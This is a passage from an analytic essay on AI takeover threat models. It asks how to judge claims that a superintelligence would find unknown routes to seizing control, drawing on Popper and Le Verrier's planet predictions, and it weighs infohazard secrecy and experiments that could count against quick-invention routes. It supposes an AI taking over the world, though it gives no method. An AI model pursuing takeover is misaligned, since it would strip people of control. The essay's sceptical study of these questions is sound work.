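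In the thought experiment about a world without examples, part of the drop in confidence would be reasonable, because nobody would have found a route to takeover. The rest might come from our habit of ignoring possibilities that aren't listed. People who cross nanotechnology off the list of methods and look at what remains will probably give too little weight to methods nobody has thought of.

But lists of obstacles are also incomplete, as the trouble with the microscope tip in Nottingham showed. An AI may have routes we haven't imagined, and those routes may have problems that neither we nor the AI has imagined. If we count only the missing routes, we will overestimate the chance of takeover.

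### What would count against an unknown route?

Nobody can argue against an unknown route the way titotal argued against the diamondoid bacteria. The philosopher Karl Popper thought a scientific theory should rule out some observations, and he pointed out that we can't refute a bare claim that something exists somewhere, because we may not have looked in the right place. "A superintelligence would find some way to win" is a claim of this kind, at least until somebody builds a superintelligence.

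Pointing to something unknown can be legitimate, though. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, proposed an unseen planet, and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that spot. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted path, so he proposed another unseen planet, called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's path with a new theory of gravity. Le Verrier's reasoning was respectable both times because he told people where to look. For AI takeover, doing the same would mean naming routes in advance, along with what each would need and how long it should take.

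Secrecy makes this question harder to answer. One commenter on titotal's post said that explaining which engineered bacteria could be dangerous would be a serious "infohazard" (information that could help someone do harm). Another joked that there was no need to worry, because they knew how to stop any engineered bacteria but couldn't reveal the method for the same reason. The joke is fair, because someone who has seen neither the plan nor the defence has no more reason to believe in one than in the other.

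Keeping a real recipe secret is still sensible. But another commenter warned that limiting who can see the arguments also limits which sceptics can test them, and that the people left discussing them will tend to be trusting. The commenter suggested having a sceptic with the right expertise, trusted by both sides, examine the plan privately, or using contracts to stop people from sharing it. Either would let outsiders learn whether a plan had survived expert criticism without learning the plan itself.

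Some evidence could count against many routes to takeover at once. The critic who wanted titotal to argue from physics pointed out that simple physical arguments rule out an AI crashing the Moon into the Earth and limit how it could cross the galaxy. But the critic didn't see how anybody could know in advance which physically possible tasks a superintelligence would fail at. Requiring a task to be physically impossible is too strict for a claim about takeover, because a takeover has to happen before people respond, and a task that is possible in principle can still take too long.

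Evidence about how much an AI can learn without experiments would be useful here. The nanotechnology founder compared inventing nanotechnology by thought alone to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back, and said that another commenter's ten thousand immortal scientists would guess no better than anyone else. That commenter thought the same scientists, given every book from before 1900 and a lot of video of the world, could probably reinvent nearly all of modern technology at the first attempt. The founder called this hindsight, since we already know that aeroplanes are possible and that people found a way to build them.

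The finger comparison goes too far, because we can learn something about untried chemistry from published chemistry. Researchers could partly test the disagreement by having AI systems design unfamiliar devices and counting how many work when first built. If the systems became much more capable and still produced about as many failed prototypes as people do, that would count against every route to takeover that depends on a quick invention.

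Deliberate searches for routes to takeover, like RAND's search for an extinction scenario, would also help. If several well-funded teams, including some who expected to succeed, spent years looking for a workable plan and found none, people who believe AI takeover is possible should become less confident. The teams' failure would be more likely if no such plan existed, though a superintelligence might still find one they had all missed.

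It would also help to know how much of an advantage extra intelligence gives in the real world. A brilliant player has an enormous advantage over an ordinary adult at chess, but almost none at noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw. Yudkowsky's general claim assumes that a struggle for control of the world is more like chess. That assumption would look much weaker if AI systems far better than people at planning turned out to be only slightly better at running companies, negotiating or finishing complicated projects on time.
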